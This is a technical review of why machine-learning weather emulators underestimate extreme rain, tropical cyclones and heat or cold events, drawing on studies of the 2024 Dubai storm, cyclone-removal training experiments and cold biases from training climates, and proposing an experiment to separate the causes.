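A storm flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 144 mm of rain at the city's airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm at the country's wettest station.

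Sun and colleagues chose this storm to test whether emulators can forecast rain heavier than any in their training data for that location. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 instead of rain gauges because the emulators were trained on ERA5 rain. In ERA5, average rain over a 100 km wide box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021. Humidity and southerly wind were each high but within their earlier range, and together they produced a flow of moisture from the south that was unprecedented for the area.

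| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rain near Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5 (the truth in this test) | 60 mm |
| Highest value in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 mm |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast far more rain than the box had ever received in the training data, and they got the timing right to within 12 hours. They underestimated rainfall over the whole event by only about 10% and 15%, respectively. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the storm was probably easier to predict than most extreme rainfall events.

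### Learning from storms elsewhere

Sun and colleagues argue that this result is an example of what they call translocation, not extrapolation. Dubai's storm came from an extratropical cyclone, the kind of low-pressure system that brings winter rain to Europe and North America. ERA5 contains many such cyclones between 20°N and 50°N with at least as much rain as Dubai's, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. A network that has learned how these storms produce rain over Florida could apply the same relationship over Arabia.

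To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours, close to the historical maximum near the city, and left Dubai's own data unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms, the cap should have made no difference. Instead, its forecast for April 2024 fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. Its wind and pressure forecasts stayed accurate, its global scores over 72 test dates hardly changed, and its tropical rain forecasts were largely unaffected.

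This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to others. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The altered data contained hundreds of strong, moist storms and paired each with at most 30 mm of rain, so even a network that could extrapolate perfectly would learn that rain stops increasing at 30 mm. Deleting the strong storms would test extrapolation more fairly, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive to retrain GraphCast from scratch.

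They also calculated which parts of the globe influence GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. The influence reached well beyond the region, and for some variables it stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They suggest that this wide view may help the network learn from distant storms, but note that the result doesn't prove it. They also mention a simpler mechanism. GraphCast uses the same weights at every location, so training on a storm over Florida also changes the forecast for Dubai, even if that forecast depends only on local weather.

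Tests on record-breaking weather use local records, for one grid cell and one calendar month, so a July temperature that breaks the record in northern France may be common in Spain. Through translocation, an emulator could do well on such records without extrapolating, and this may partly explain why the probabilistic emulators that Wessel and colleagues tested did well on record heat.

### Stronger storms and weaker forecasts

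Rarity does not seem to be the only reason GraphCast underestimates extremes, because it also underestimates storms weaker than one in its training data. Sun and colleagues examined its five-day forecasts of the five wettest extratropical cyclones between 20°N and 50°N in 2020–2023, years that GraphCast had not trained on. Each cyclone produced 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but the forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a storm with 126 mm.

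Failure to extrapolate cannot explain this result, because the storms were within the training range. Data imbalance can, since storms this strong are rare even in four decades of global data, and so can smoothing. Sun and colleagues also chose the storms by their outcome, so even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would have been too weak for them. Part of the problem seems to arise early in the forecast. Across all forecasts for April 2024, both GraphCast and FuXi predicted too few heavy rain totals just one day ahead, and the shortage was larger at days 5 and 10.

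Sun and colleagues attribute most of FuXi's five-day shortfall for the Dubai storm to spectral bias. FuXi forecast 44 mm of rain one day ahead, above the local maximum of 33 mm, so the event's rarity did not prevent it from forecasting an unprecedented amount. Five days ahead, it forecast only about 25 mm. The event was equally rare at both lead times, so they conclude that smoothing caused the decline.

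That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish spectral bias in the strict sense. The storm would also weaken between day 1 and day 5 in a perfect conditional-mean forecast, because its position, strength and timing become less certain. Sun and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include this effect, but in the terms used here the decline shows smoothing of unknown origin.

GraphCast's forecast suggests that uncertainty does not fully explain why FuXi halved the rain. Both networks were trained to minimise average error, yet GraphCast still forecast over 50 mm five days ahead. If the storm was predictable enough to justify that forecast, FuXi smoothed the rain more than necessary, possibly because it was trained for long lead times. Alternatively, GraphCast, whose training roll-outs stop at three days, may have produced a sharper forecast than an ideal five-day average and been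 right by chance.

Global spectra are not enough to determine whether smoothing caused a model to underestimate a particular extreme. The effective resolutions that Kasteleyn and colleagues measured for wind at five days correspond to a blur of about 115 km for GraphCast and 96 km for FuXi. A round area of rain 100 km wide would keep 43% of its peak under the first blur and 52% under the second. GraphCast kept more than 80% of the Dubai peak and FuXi about 42%, so GraphCast evidently smoothed this storm much less than it smooths the average one. In the rain spectrum, FuXi loses more energy than GraphCast, but that spectrum is also a global average.

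Rarity could also contribute to a decline with lead time. An emulator runs on its own output, so a small pull towards familiar weather at each step compounds. If FuXi had weakened the unusual flow of moisture enough to reduce the rain by 3.5% per six-hour step, the 16 steps between day 1 and day 5 would have taken it from 44 mm to 25 mm. A comparison with ordinary rainstorms would test this explanation. If FuXi loses the same fraction of their peaks over the same four days, the rarity of the Dubai storm had little to do with the decline.

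### Training without the strongest cyclones

A controlled experiment removes most of these ambiguities. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an early emulator from Nvidia, on different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The versions differed only in their training examples and shared the same architecture, grid and training procedure, so smoothing should affect them about equally.

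The team measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which eliminated roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones (the top three of five categories) and about a quarter of the training data. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which they treated as Category 5. For each training set, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

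| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Intensify strongly, but end up somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same as with everything |
| All strong cyclones removed | Barely fall below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific only | Intensify there, often to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Intensify there, often to well below 970 hPa |

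For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on complete data took the storm's pressure below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and its pressure then stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

The networks trained without strong cyclones failed even when the forecast started from an already strong storm. They weakened the storm towards the pressures in their training data instead of letting it intensify. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. These networks matched the others on global weather, storm tracks and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, so the problem did not show up in any of the usual scores.

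This is the clearest evidence that missing examples alone can make an emulator underestimate extremes. The control with a random quarter of the data removed shows that the smaller amount of data was not responsible. Smoothing cannot explain the difference either, since the networks trained on complete data used the same loss and produced much stronger storms.

The two regional versions also confirm that translocation works for cyclones. The network trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 storms tested there and did worse on the rest. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of strong storms in training may explain the remaining gap. This would be an effect of data imbalance, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the removed cyclones, but differences between the two oceans could also contribute.

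The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many extratropical cyclones with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds near the centre, whereas extratropical cyclones draw on temperature contrasts and may have light winds where the pressure is lowest. The training data included low pressures but lacked examples of the pattern that links them to strong winds in the tropics.

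The experiment does not show how much of the full version's shortfall comes from rarity. Even with every strong storm in its training data, FourCastNet made Category 5 cyclones too weak, and Sun and colleagues name both data imbalance and blurring as possible reasons. The test is also severe, because it leaves a gap of 18 hPa between the strongest storms in training and the storms to forecast, while most real records exceed their predecessors by much less. FourCastNet is also an old and relatively small emulator. Sun and colleagues expect newer ones to behave the same way because they learn the same way, but did not test this.

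Evidence from a different forecast range is consistent with this. Messori and colleagues describe an emulator, FuXi-S2S, that forecast cold spells over Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, further ahead than physics-based systems could. It did worse when the cold came from an unusual circulation pattern with few counterparts in the training data.

### What a heat dome can reveal

Smoothing is easier to separate from the other causes of underestimation in heat domes than in storms, because heat domes are much larger. By the blur formula used earlier, GraphCast's five-day blur of about 107 km would lower the peak of a heat dome 1,000 km wide by about 1%, which is less than 0.2 K on a 15 K anomaly. A 28% reduction would require a blur about 620 km wide, which would leave only about 2% of the energy in waves 2,000 km long. The emulators trained on squared error are far less smooth than that at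 five days.

However, a conditional mean can be too mild over a large area without looking blurred. If a heat dome is equally likely to be 12 K or 18 K above normal, the mean forecast is 15 K across the whole dome. This matters most at long lead times. One or two days ahead, the large-scale weather is nearly certain, so a two-day forecast that makes a large heat dome several degrees too cool would point to data imbalance, a failure to extrapolate or a cold bias.

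Garg and colleagues propose a formula for the underestimation of unprecedented extremes. Let $u_{\max}$ be the largest value in the training data and $u_{\max}+\delta$ a new record. They state that the average forecast error is then approximately

$$-\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \alpha=f'_{\text{true}}(u_{\max})-f'_\theta(u_{\max})$$

where $f_{\text{true}}$ is the true response of the weather to its starting state, $f_\theta$ is the network's response, and the primes denote slopes. The proof approximates both responses by straight lines near $u_{\max}$. A network trained on squared error learns the conditional mean, whose slope is flatter than the true one, so $\alpha$ is positive and the shortfall grows in proportion to the margin of the record.

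The argument is mostly about averaging, although Garg and colleagues present it as a limit on extrapolation. The flattening exists on both sides of $u_{\max}$, and the proof would work equally well at any other high value. In the earlier Gaussian example, a perfect conditional mean with a correlation $\rho$ to the truth misses a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of every extreme, whether or not it is a record. The formula also leaves out any error the network already makes at $u_{\max}$, which is where the effect of data imbalance would appear.

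They tested the formula on ten emulators and four events: the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the July 2023 European heatwave, the February 2021 Texas freeze, and Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. They selected grid points where ERA5 was more than two standard deviations above normal for heat, or below normal for cold, and plotted the forecast error against the size of the departure. The slope estimates $\alpha$. Departures of two standard deviations are unusual but not unprecedented, so the test measures how forecasts behave in the tails in general.

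| Event, 5 days ahead | Estimated $\alpha$ | Correlation at which a perfect average forecast has the same slope |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves, highest value (Aurora) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Cold outbreaks, lowest value | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Cold outbreaks, highest value | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The last column comes from setting $\alpha=1-\rho^2$. An emulator whose five-day temperature forecasts had such correlations with the truth would produce these slopes even if it had no difficulty with rare events. To attribute part of a slope to rarity, one would first have to measure the slope on ordinary days and subtract it.

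The differences between emulators are more informative. The slope for AIFS was almost zero (0.001) in the Pacific Northwest heatwave, but about 0.44 in both cold outbreaks. Garg and colleagues attribute the good result on heat to ECMWF's more varied training data, and suggest that ERA5 represents cold outbreaks poorly. The first explanation is doubtful because Aurora, which trained on reanalysis, operational analyses and climate simulations, had the steepest slope for heat in the same study.

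Uncertainty about position could explain the contrast between heat and cold just as well. An Arctic outbreak often arrives behind a sharp front. Suppose the front separates air masses 30 K apart and its position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 100 km. At a point 100 km behind the front's expected position, there is a 16% chance that the cold air hasn't arrived, so a forecast averaged over the possible positions is 4.8 K too warm. The same uncertainty has almost no effect in the middle of a heat dome, hundreds of kilometres from any boundary. A map of the errors would help distinguish smoothing from a lack of examples, because smoothing should concentrate the errors along the edges of the cold air, while a lack of examples should leave the interior too warm as well.

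### A training climate colder than today's

Blurring redistributes heat without removing any, so it cannot make a forecast colder on average. Yet emulators tend to be too cold. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) compared winter (December to February) land temperatures from two weather emulators, FourCastNetv2 and Pangu-Weather, with ERA5 for 2020–2025. They also tested the climate emulator ACE2 on 1996–2010, a period excluded from its training data.

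| Emulator | Average error | Centre of the training period |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNetv2, 2 days ahead | −0.35 K | 1997 |
| FourCastNetv2, 9 days ahead | −0.45 K | 1997 |
| Pangu-Weather, 2 days ahead | −0.26 K | 1998 |
| Pangu-Weather, 9 days ahead | −0.07 K | 1998 |
| ACE2, long run | −0.35 K | About 1975 |

The forecast temperatures looked most like those from 15 to 20 years earlier, and the lag was even longer in the eastern United States. Repeating the temperatures from nine days earlier gave the right average climate because those temperatures already included the recent warming.

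The weather emulators' cold bias was strongest at high temperatures. Nine days ahead, the hottest 10% of forecasts were 0.91 K too cold for FourCastNetv2 and 0.34 K too cold for Pangu-Weather. Among the coldest 10%, FourCastNetv2 had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm. In the training data, temperatures in the range of today's coldest 10% were two to three times as common as temperatures in the range of today's hottest 10%. Landsberg and Barnes therefore interpret the bias as a pull towards the average of the training data.

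ACE2's largest errors were instead in the cold tail. Its training data go back to 1940, and over that longer period the coldest winter days have warmed more than the warmest ones. Its bias was also largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most. Both patterns arise because each emulator is most wrong where the present differs most from its training data. ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the bias.

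Landsberg and Barnes also cite a test by Rackow and colleagues of models in different climates. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS generally forecast temperatures that were too high in 1955 conditions, slightly too low in 2023 conditions and much too low in simulated 2049 conditions. This change in the sign of the error is hard to explain except as a bias towards the climate of the training period.

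The weather forecasts are harder to interpret for two reasons. Pangu-Weather's bias shrank between day 2 and day 9, whereas a steady pull towards the past should make it grow. The forecasts also started from the American weather service's analyses but were evaluated against ERA5, so a temperature difference between the two datasets may account for some of the bias. ACE2 avoids the second problem because it ran for decades without new observations.

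The bias is too small to explain a heat dome that is several degrees too mild, but it can make heat warnings much rarer. If daily temperatures at a site have a standard deviation of 4 K, a forecast that is 0.9 K too cold will exceed a threshold two standard deviations above the mean about 43% less often than it should.

### Remedies aimed at rarity

The simplest remedy for data imbalance is to weight errors on extremes more heavily in the loss. Garg and colleagues recommend doing this for grid points above, say, the 95th or 99th percentile, or using losses that target extreme quantiles directly.

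With squared error, such weights come at a price. Suppose that a certain starting state leads to 10 mm of rain one time in five and to no rain otherwise. The conditional mean is 2 mm. If the loss counts errors on the rainy outcomes five times, the best forecast becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times5\times10}{0.2\times5+0.8\times1}\approx5.6\ \text{mm}$$

This forecast is closer to the extreme but almost three times the true average of 2 mm, so the network would raise many more false alarms. Training on five copies of every rainy example has the same effect. Weighting examples by their starting state avoids the distortion. If every example that begins with an unusually strong flow of moisture counts five times, whether or not rain follows, the best forecast remains 2 mm and the network still devotes more of its training to the rare situation.

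The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Biegert and colleagues used to score forecasts of records, can serve this purpose in training ensemble emulators, because forecasting the true probabilities still gives the best score on average.

Another option for diffusion emulators is to change the noise they start from, which is usually Gaussian and so very rarely contains very large values. Garg and colleagues describe work by Pandey and colleagues, who used noise from a Student-t distribution, which produces large values more often. On high-resolution American weather data, the standard model underestimated the probability of strong updraughts and heavy concentrations of water, and the altered model covered more of their range.

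Messori and colleagues' review describes a remedy for smoothing that adds no rare events to the training data. FuXi-Extreme uses a diffusion model to restore fine detail to FuXi's surface forecasts. It beat both FuXi and HRES at detecting extreme rain, wind and temperature worldwide, but trailed HRES on cyclone intensity. Restoring detail therefore recovered a good part of the missing extremes but left the cyclones too weak. The remaining underestimation could come from ERA5's own weak cyclones or from the scarcity of strong ones in the training data.

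None of these methods can teach a network about storms that are absent from its training data. Giving such storms more weight, for example, has no effect if there are none to weight. Sun and colleagues make this point in their cyclone study and argue that the examples must come from a source other than the training data. They consider other generative networks a poor source, because nobody has shown that such networks produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data, and networks that train repeatedly on their own output deteriorate.

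They prefer rare-event simulation with physics-based models. A researcher starts many simulations, pauses them at intervals, stops those drifting away from the extreme of interest, and continues those heading towards it as several slightly altered copies. After a few rounds, most of the computing time goes to runs with extreme outcomes, and the method tracks how improbable each one is. An emulator can speed this up by quickly estimating which runs are promising, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). Researchers have used the sampling method to produce extremes that no one has observed and to estimate how often they should occur. Both of Sun and colleagues' studies propose adding those events to an emulator's training data as the next step.

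Rare-event simulation selects runs by their outcome, so a network that trains on the extreme runs as though they were typical will learn that ordinary storms usually become catastrophic, as in the weighted rain example. To prevent this, the loss has to weight the runs by the probabilities that the method records.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, create unseen storms in another way. They start with a real hurricane and use a weather model's gradients with respect to its starting state to adjust that state in small steps until the simulated storm develops as they want. Small changes to the initial weather turned Hurricane Fiona (2022) into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked on four other Atlantic hurricanes. They suggest synthetic training data as one use for these storms,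 but such data would be only as trustworthy as the weather model is for conditions that no one has measured.

The cold bias is simpler to remedy in principle. Landsberg and Barnes mention adding climate simulations of future decades to the training data and expressing the inputs in forms that change little as the climate warms. Relative humidity, for example, changes much less with warming than the amount of water vapour does.

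### An experiment that would separate the causes

The cyclone experiment changed only the training examples, while Subich and colleagues changed only the loss when they retrained GraphCast with AMSE. Varying both in one experiment would show how much each contributes. The same network would be trained separately on data with all the strong storms, a tenth of them or none, using either squared error or an ensemble loss that preserves small scales. Smoothing is the main cause if the ensemble loss eliminates the shortfall in peak strength even when strong storms are scarce, and rarity is the main cause if the shortfall depends mostly on the number of strong storms.

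Such a test would work best with a long simulation from a physics-based model instead of ERA5. Hundreds of simulated years would contain enough extreme storms to remove some from training and still have plenty for testing. Researchers could also restart the model many times from almost identical states before each test storm and average the results. That average is the true conditional mean, which nobody can calculate for the real atmosphere. The gap between the storm and this average is due to training with squared error. Any further gap between the average and the network's forecast comes from learning, and the part that closes as training storms are added is due to data imbalance. Any gap that remains when storms are plentiful and affects only small features would be the best candidate for spectral bias. Training on the early, cooler part of a warming simulation and testing on the later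 part would also measure the cold bias.

The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute for a small emulator. Sun and colleagues needed about 28 GPU-days per FourCastNet network, so three sets of examples, two losses and five repetitions would take at least 840 GPU-days. An ensemble loss would take more because it runs the network at least twice per example. A first step that needs less compute would be to fine-tune the existing networks that never trained on strong cyclones, using AMSE. If the fine-tuned networks recover small scales but still don't deepen Category 5 storms below about 980 hPa, smoothing was not what limited the storms' predicted intensity.
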